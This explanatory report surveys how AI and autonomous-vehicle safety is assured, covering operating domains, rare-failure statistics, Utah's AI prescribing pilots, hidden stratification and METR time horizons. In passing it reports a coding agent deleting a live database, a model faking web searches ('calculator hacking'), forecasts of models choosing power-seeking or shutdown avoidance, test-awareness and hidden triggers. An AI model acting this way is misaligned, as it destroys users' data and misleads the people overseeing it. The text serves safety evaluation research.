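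It is worse if the maker narrows the domain after seeing the failures. Suppose the taxi hits the child, and the maker then excludes streets where children may be standing behind parked lorries. The taxi's sensors cannot detect a child behind a lorry, so the taxi cannot detect that it is about to leave its domain. The new exclusion would reclassify the accident as outside the domain but would not prevent similar accidents. So the maker should fix the domain before testing begins, and should exclude a condition only if the vehicle or its operator can detect it in time to act.

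Narrow domains can also be useful within a car without limiting where it can drive. Bloomfield and Rushby propose giving a car several simple backup systems, each suited to one small set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward radar that triggers emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car. A separate detector would choose between the backups. If it chooses correctly, a backup suited to the conditions should raise fewer false alarms and brake less abruptly than one designed for every road.

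### The domain that a learned system reacts to

Engineers describe a system's operating domain in words such as "rain" and "pedestrian", but a neural network receives arrays of numbers and learns its own ways of dividing them up. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that the network therefore has an actual domain that differs from the one its engineers wrote. In their example, the image-recognition model YOLOv5 was given a photograph of street art on a building and labelled it as a bus.

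The imaginary taxi's domain does not exclude murals, and there seems to be little reason anyone would have thought to exclude them. Conversely, Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that fog or rain will impair a network just because it impairs people. This gap between the conditions people expect to cause failures and those that do hardly arises for an ordinary component. Engineers build a pump to work within a range of temperatures, and a simple sensor can show when the temperature is outside that range.

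Ryan and McDermid think that adding detail to the written domain and training on more unusual cases would at best close a few more gaps, and might give engineers false confidence. They would rather have engineers probe the trained network to find where it actually works, describe the gaps in terms a safety analyst can use, and protect the vehicle from those gaps by other means. Engineers would retrain the network only when a gap was serious and they had no better remedy, because retraining can shift the network's domain and force them to repeat the analysis.

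Ryan and McDermid say they do not know how feasible this is. Their short position paper has no experiment, and one mural cannot show how large the gap usually is. But the mural does show that the network can get a situation wrong even when it satisfies every line of the written domain. The written domain settles who is responsible for a failure, but evidence that the system works throughout the domain has to come from somewhere else.

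The vehicle may not detect such a gap either. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a perception system that cannot detect white trucks against clouds. It builds a picture of the road without the truck, predicts that no truck will appear, and receives sensor readings that seem to confirm the prediction, so there is no warning before the car hits the truck. They suggest combining different kinds of sensors and software, in the hope that these do not share a blind spot.

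### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

A large language model can draft a contract, debug a program or advise on a rash. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can work out the hazards of a specific system from its function and surroundings, but for a generic model they would have to consider everything people might ask it to do and everywhere they might use it. One can conclude that such a model has no domain, because a domain that included every situation would leave no boundary to test and no situation in which the model ought to stop. A Level 5 car also has an unlimited domain, but its makers at least know that its task is driving.

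The usual reply is that each deployment can have a domain even if the model has none. Khlaaf (2023) proposed this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security firm Trail of Bits. She compares it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first, and that developers should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately.

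Khlaaf describes each use under five headings:

- the application, with 17 fields such as health, finance and law
- the people involved, including users, those whose data the system processes, and anyone meant to supervise it
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
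- the assets at stake, such as data, money and equipment

The assessors go through combinations of these headings and list the hazards each one suggests. They rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, decide on countermeasures, and rate it again, repeating until no unacceptable risk remains. In her example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on data that under-represent some groups of patients may classify a cancer on darker skin as benign. She rates this "critical" in severity and "probable" in likelihood.

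The headings help assessors think of hazards they might otherwise miss, but they do little to define which situations the system is allowed to face. A taxi can check for snow and stop, but "race" and "money" describe who or what could suffer, not when a system should switch itself off. Someone still has to turn the assessment into rules about what the system accepts and what it may do. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, calling this an unsolved problem for AI systems.

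### Safety in a context and safety of the model

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two approaches to assessing safety. Traditional safety engineers assess a product where people will use it, which the paper calls downstream safety. Companies that build the most capable general models mostly assess what the model can do in any setting, such as evade human control or help someone make a weapon, which the paper calls upstream safety.

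A humanoid robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to disable it before they come near. Assessing the robot without its setting would not lead engineers to either measure.

Even simple components are hard to assess without knowing how they will be used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric car motor, which a carmaker might fit to every wheel, only the rear wheels, or an axle. One of them advised on such a motor, and they report that analysing all the possible arrangements is more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

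The researchers want to connect the two kinds of assessment in a single safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One part would cover the general model, using tests of its capabilities and safeguards. Other parts would cover any version adapted to a specific purpose, the wider system around it, and ethical questions such as fairness. Weaknesses the developer finds in the model would be turned into questions about the deployment. For instance, if a model does worse on data unlike its training data, a carmaker moving from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ in ways that could cause a crash. The researchers describe this link as a subject for further research, and there is no routine procedure for it yet.

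Enforcing the boundary is harder for a chatbot than for a taxi in one respect, because a user can leave the domain by typing a question about something else. Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the model with simpler systems that check its behaviour, but they concede that these systems may also need AI to understand what is going on. McDermid and colleagues add that two models trained on the same data are likely to share limitations, so a second model may miss the same departures from the domain as the first.

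Permissions can sometimes keep agents that act through software within their domain. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its live database, could have confined the agent to a test copy. The agent would not have needed to recognize that it was leaving its domain, because it would have been unable to leave.

Defining a domain helps much less in judging whether a model has a dangerous capability. A company can restrict its acne assistant to questions about acne, but someone who steals the underlying model, or downloads it if it is public, can ignore the restriction and use the model for anything it is able to do. Upstream assessments therefore still matter even when every official deployment is carefully restricted.

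### A written domain for prescribing acne treatment

In October 2026 Utah announced a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit. The system can write a patient's first prescription, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The list therefore leaves out isotretinoin capsules, an effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. This limits the harm from a wrong prescription, however often the system makes one.

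Software can easily check whether a drug is on the list, but it is harder to check whether the patient belongs in the domain, since rosacea, for example, can look like acne. If the system is unsure, its equivalent of pulling over would be to prescribe nothing and send the patient to a doctor. Whether that is safe depends on the use, so no single fallback suits every medical AI. With acne, the delay usually does little harm, but in the hospital cases described earlier, where most of the severe errors were omissions, doing nothing could be the dangerous choice.

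The legal terms treat failures inside and outside the boundary differently. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules only for the activities in Nolla's written proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the system's authorized outputs. If Nolla acts outside the agreement, the state can remove it from the programme immediately, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*. The agreement also states that Utah is not endorsing the technology.

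Utah had already set a different boundary for another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions written by a licensed professional. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system may renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. Doctronic's system handles many more drugs than Nolla's but makes a narrower decision about each. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

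Both pilots loosen human oversight in stages. For Nolla's first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription and can stop an error before it reaches the patient. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews decisions afterwards and can only correct errors that have already happened. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample and may never see some errors. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes Doctronic's plan, in which clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. Counting by class makes sense for such a varied list, because a clean record with birth control is weak evidence about psychiatric drugs.

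These schedules work best for errors common enough to show up in the early stages. A dangerous mistake that happens once in 2,000 patients would probably not appear among 500, so the physicians would still relax their checks on schedule.

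## How can failures too rare to appear in a test be estimated?

Suppose the acne-prescribing system treats its first 500 patients in Utah without a dangerous mistake. The true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. If every patient has the same independent chance p of suffering such a mistake, the chance that n patients in a row avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

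- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would have no failures.

For 500 patients the bound is 0.6%, or one in 167. The same bound applies to a benchmark of 500 tasks, so a perfect score cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 170.

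To show that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, an evaluator needs about 3 million tasks without a failure. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 4.7 million tasks in total. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure.

Repeating the tasks does not solve this problem. Running 500 tasks six times gives 3,000 runs, but they still cover only the situations in those 500 tasks. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones in the test. If the first 500 patients are mostly young adults with ordinary acne, their results are weak evidence about a 60-year-old with rosacea.

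### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

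This best case assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take even more driving. Getting within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence would require (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

| Miles needed to show that the cars' rate is… | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
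|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Within 20% of a measured value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the bottom row are for cars that really are 20% better and a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table shows that test driving works reasonably well for crashes but badly for deaths, so it provides the least evidence about the most serious failures.

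At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a fleet that size is more or less a deployment, and the public would bear the risk while the company collected the evidence. The company would also keep updating the software, and miles driven by an old version count in full only if the update introduced no new failures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods besides test driving, and that regulators should plan to revise their rules as pilot studies produce evidence.

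Even an accurately measured death rate would not show how the risk is distributed. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Phil Koopman wrote that concentrations of risk also affect whether people accept the technology. One of his examples is risk transfer. A fleet that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians would do well in the table above, and pedestrians would have good reason to object.

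### Why many kinds of rare failure are harder than one

The mileage calculation treats all deaths as one kind of event, but a car can crash in many ways, and developers fix the ones they see. How much safer these fixes make the car depends on how the risk is spread across the kinds of failure. For example, two cars might each have one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. Car E has ten kinds of failure, each happening once in 10,000 hours, while Car F has 100,000 kinds, each happening once in 100 million hours.

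After 100,000 hours of testing, each car has failed about 100 times. E's developers have seen each of the car's ten kinds of failure about ten times, and once they fix them all, the car is nearly free of dangerous failures. F's developers have seen about 100 different kinds, almost none of them twice. Fixing all 100 would remove 0.1% of the risk, and the car would still fail about once per 1,000 hours. To remove half the risk this way, they would have to test for 69 million hours.

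F's failures have a heavy tail, meaning that very rare kinds together account for much of the risk. Developers can check for a heavy tail by counting the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. They can then divide this count by the testing time to estimate the rate of failures of kinds not yet seen, a standard method due to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The estimate is about 100 per 100,000 hours for F, which is nearly its whole original rate, and close to zero for E. It depends on deciding when two failures are of the same kind, which isn't always obvious.

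*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that real driving is hard to make safe because dangerous events are rare and driving situations have many variables. A crash may require a particular combination of speeds, positions, weather and behaviour, and there are too many combinations to list. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity" and note that medical diagnosis and aerospace have similar problems.

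### A test set of rare driving scenes

If ordinary driving contains too few hard cases, a developer can collect them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did this for its public test set, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The set contains 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long with views from eight cameras. The researchers sorted driving logs into 11 categories, including construction sites, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris such as furniture or animals. They then searched the logs with hand-written rules and an AI model that interprets images.

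In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept about 30%, or 0.03% of the original driving.

The test gives a system the camera images, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The system must then plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Such plans are usually scored by their distance from the path the car actually took, but in an emergency several paths may be reasonable. Automatic safety scores also work poorly in these scenes, because they may penalize a car for leaving the road when that is the best way to avoid a crash, and because the time until a collision with a flock of birds is hard to calculate.

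Waymo had experts rate three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, making sure at least one scored above 6. A system's score depends on how closely its plan matches the paths the experts preferred. This comes closer to grading severity than a distance measure does, although the experts rated driving quality, not the harm that would result.

Although the scenes are rare for a benchmark, they are far more common than fatal crashes. They make up about one mile in 3,300, while human drivers have one death per 92 million miles. A system that planned well in all 1,505 clips reserved for testing could still fail in one out of 500 such scenes. The search also finds only scenes that its rules, the AI model or the reviewers flag as unusual. They might all classify a street as ordinary even though the car's own network mistakes a mural there for a bus.

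### Making rare events common in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous events as frequent as they like and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose a car ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car hits it in one of every 100 such cases. The crash rate is then one per million trips, and an engineer who simulated ordinary traffic would need 100 million trips to see about 100 crashes. She can do the following instead:

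1. She makes the car ahead brake violently on half of all simulated trips, which is 5,000 times too often.
2. She runs 20,000 trips. About 10,000 include violent braking, and about 100 of those end in a crash.
3. She counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash, to undo the exaggeration.
4. She divides the total, 100/5,000 = 0.02, by 20,000 trips and gets one crash per million trips.

She gets the same answer from one five-thousandth as many trips, but she had to know which event to exaggerate. Suppose the car also crashes on one in every 50,000 trips without violent braking, because a shadow confuses it. Her simulation includes about 10,000 such trips, so she has an 82% chance of seeing none of these crashes. In that case, she would report one crash per million trips when the true figure was 21.

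She also had to know how often violent braking happens in real traffic. If it happens on one trip in 1,000, her estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations won't fix this. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that recorded traffic data often contain only typical behaviour. They tried to fill the gap with a model of imperfectly rational drivers, which relies on an assumption about how people behave in place of the missing data.

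Engineers can search for dangerous situations more efficiently if the simulator measures how close each trip came to a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates how often the shortest time to collision during a trip falls below a safety threshold in standard traffic. The paper uses this measure instead of a strict definition of correct driving because a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck may have done the right thing.

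A measure of closeness also allows a technique called splitting. The engineer keeps the tenth of simulated trips that came closest to a crash, restarts from them with small random changes, keeps the closest tenth again, and so on. If the fifth round reaches actual crashes, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. According to *SCARCE* (2026), ordinary sampling takes about 10 million runs to estimate a probability that small to within 10%.

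Splitting is harder to apply to a chatbot, because there is no obvious way to measure how close a harmless answer is to a harmful one. *SCARCE* proposes learning such a measure from data. The method is meant to estimate how often a model breaks its safety rules when a given fraction of its users are trying to make it do so. Someone has to supply that fraction, and if nearly all violations come from those users, doubling the fraction roughly doubles the estimate.

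### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refused 100 times may still get a harmful answer eventually. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of this the query's elicitation probability. It plays the part that time to collision plays for a car, because it shows how close a query came to causing a failure. Their forecast has four steps:

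1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these points and extend it to the rarer, more dangerous queries that a larger deployment would include.

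The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. On this plot, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose that among 100 queries the most dangerous one gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and that among 1,000 queries the figure is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by another third at each further step:

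| Number of queries | Harmful answers to the most dangerous query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this with 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the most dangerous of 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

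They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down, under 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. On individual questions, their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model's answers to them may differ from what it would do as an agent.

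A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too imprecise for setting a safety limit, but it could still warn a developer that a system with no failures in testing will produce some in large-scale use.

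The forecast can go badly wrong if a dangerous kind of query is missing from the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when users change. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that the forecast can fail even when the source stays the same. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to a sample without attacks describes only the ordinary prompts.

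Forecasts for real prompts have also been too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages to chatbots that their dataset marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They underestimated this probability for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

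One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. The method repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a test on a simple agent that moves through a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps, layouts with many traps made up only 0.15% of the total, so a sample of 96 usually contained none. The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to perform better did about as well, reducing it by a factor of 15.

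In a game where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, the new training had a much clearer advantage over ordinary safety training, with an improvement factor of about 60 compared with less than 6. A model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. The researchers checked for this in larger models. Their trained model revealed the password in none of 8,064 sampled replies, while the original revealed it in 388.

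### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Researchers can also try to calculate a rare failure's probability from the model itself. Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave random text to language models of one to four layers and tried to estimate how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice for the next token. They had already measured the true probabilities using about 4 billion random inputs, and they picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

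One approach was importance sampling, as in the traffic example. The researchers favoured inputs that made the model more likely to produce the target token, then reweighted the results. The other approach used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. The researchers split the activations from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real runs into about 4 billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

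Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if it finds at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger might pose the same problem.

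Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reported that on the same test problems, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The estimates from recombined activations were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

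Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the activations. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. The method they ranked first depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the one that tends to overestimate.

These experiments concerned single tokens, whereas an agent does harm through a long series of actions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, worry that an agent might, on a very rare run, delete a database or make an irreversible payment. They keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's output. They alter a copy of the model until it produces the failure often, sample from the copy, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

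These weights multiply from token to token. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the copy does, the output's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and one such output can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore limit how far the copy departs from the original during training.

The tests covered more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. In the setting where the answers could best be checked, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The test models were GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Both are tiny by current standards, and neither was acting as an agent. An agent's run may be thousands of tokens long,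 so far more weights could be multiplied together.

Other researchers avoid building an altered copy of the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics and chemistry. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. At intervals, they use the model's internal activations to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure, and shift effort towards those. They report better efficiency and reliability than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, including with modern large models.

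All these methods estimate the probability of a failure that someone has already defined, for a chosen prompt or set of prompts. A developer who calculates that a model deletes files once in a billion runs of one prompt still knows little about how likely it is to delete files when given customers' prompts.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) estimated such failures using real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour before and after release.

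Most predictions for three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The predictions were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by half or more.

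The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculated that without the software differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the test has to match the system's real environment as well as its real inputs.

Estimates are also more reliable if the model cannot tell that it is being tested, since it might behave better when it can. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

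Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. If OpenAI let an unreleased model act on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools, and gave it a copy of the relevant code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

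Sample size still limits what this approach can find. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest also using importance sampling here, by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Oversampling would not help with failures that depend on an ability the old model lacked. If the new model is the first that can make payments, the old conversations will contain few requests that lead it to send money to the wrong person.

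## On which tasks do AI systems fail, and can people predict it?

An average can hide a high failure rate in one group of cases. Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and 1,000 of the X-rays show one. In 800 of these, a doctor has already treated the patient by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The program finds 95% of those cases (760) and 60% of the other 200 (120). It finds 88% overall, but it misses 40% of the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

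The numbers above are invented, but Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the same pattern in a public collection of X-rays. They measured how often a network gave a higher score to a random image with a collapsed lung than to a random image without one. The figure was 87% overall, 94% when the collapsed lung was being treated with a chest drain and 77% when it wasn't. The network had apparently learned to recognize the drain as well as the collapsed lung.

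The researchers call this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that differ in appearance and clinical importance, but it doesn't specify which kind an image shows. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the system handles worst. For the imaginary program, that is 60%. Developers can also train a network to improve its worst-group accuracy, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) names GroupDRO as the standard method. GroupDRO adjusts the network to reduce the error on the group where it is currently highest, rather than the average error, as ordinary training does.

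Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably takes many test cases per group. If a system is right 90% of the time in each of 50 groups, and an evaluator tests 20 cases per group, there is an 89% chance that at least one group will score 75% or less by luck. The group with the lowest accuracy may not be the one where errors do the most harm, so the evaluator still has to grade how severe the errors are.

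### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

To calculate worst-group accuracy, someone has to know the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find them:

- Schema completion: experts list the subtypes that matter and label the test images accordingly. This is reliable but slow, and it finds only groups the experts thought of.
- Error auditing: someone looks through the system's mistakes for a pattern, such as a lack of drains. This can turn up surprises, if the auditor recognizes them.
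- Algorithmic measurement: a program sorts images with the same label into clusters that look alike to the network, then compares the error rates of the clusters. A person examines any cluster with many errors to see what its images share.

Clustering needs no extra labels, but it can miss some groups of errors. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training tends to make a network discard details that do not help it tell one diagnosis from another, such as how a scanner processed the image. If one scanner's images cause errors, the network's internal representations may lack the detail that sets those images apart, in which case clustering the representations will not find the group. Hospital records may not help either, because they often omit such technical details.

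Some training methods are designed to need fewer group labels. One of them trains a network, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. But *Beyond Metadata* points out that such methods generally still require at least some information about the groups. A hospital that wants to know which patients it should not use the system for also needs a description of the group it does poorly on, which a list of misclassified images doesn't provide.

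### Ordering tasks by length

The tasks that AI agents do are too varied to sort into a list of groups, as patients can be, so evaluators have looked for a scale to order them by. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of leading models, orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They paid professionals to attempt software tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. The tasks took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One was a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, and another was eight hours of work speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Agents then attempted each task several times, and the researchers fitted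 a curve to each agent's results:

- p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half.

The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent works for two hours.

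By 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's suite of 228 tasks, which METR warned could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results on new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling about every 3.6 months.

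The scale is based on less evidence for long tasks than for short ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the older suite that take eight hours or more. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the new suite are also estimates.

### What reliability costs

Few companies would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time unless the result was easy to check. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for estimating how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. It assumes a constant hazard: each minute that a task would take a human carries the same chance of a mistake that ruins the whole task. This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps that all had to succeed.

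Under this assumption, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, 25% for a 54-hour task and 12.5% for an 81-hour task. If the required success rate is p, the longest suitable task for this agent is 27 hours × log p ÷ log 0.5.

| Required success rate | Longest task under constant hazard |
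|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

Requiring a 99% success rate instead of 50% shortens an AI system's horizon, the longest task it can complete at that rate, by a factor of 69. If horizons at every success rate kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach 27 hours.

METR's figures suggest that requiring even 80% reliability shortens the time horizon more than the model implies. The model predicts an 80% horizon about one-third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In February 2026, METR estimated these horizons at 63 minutes and 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 14.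 Part of that gap may have come from a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

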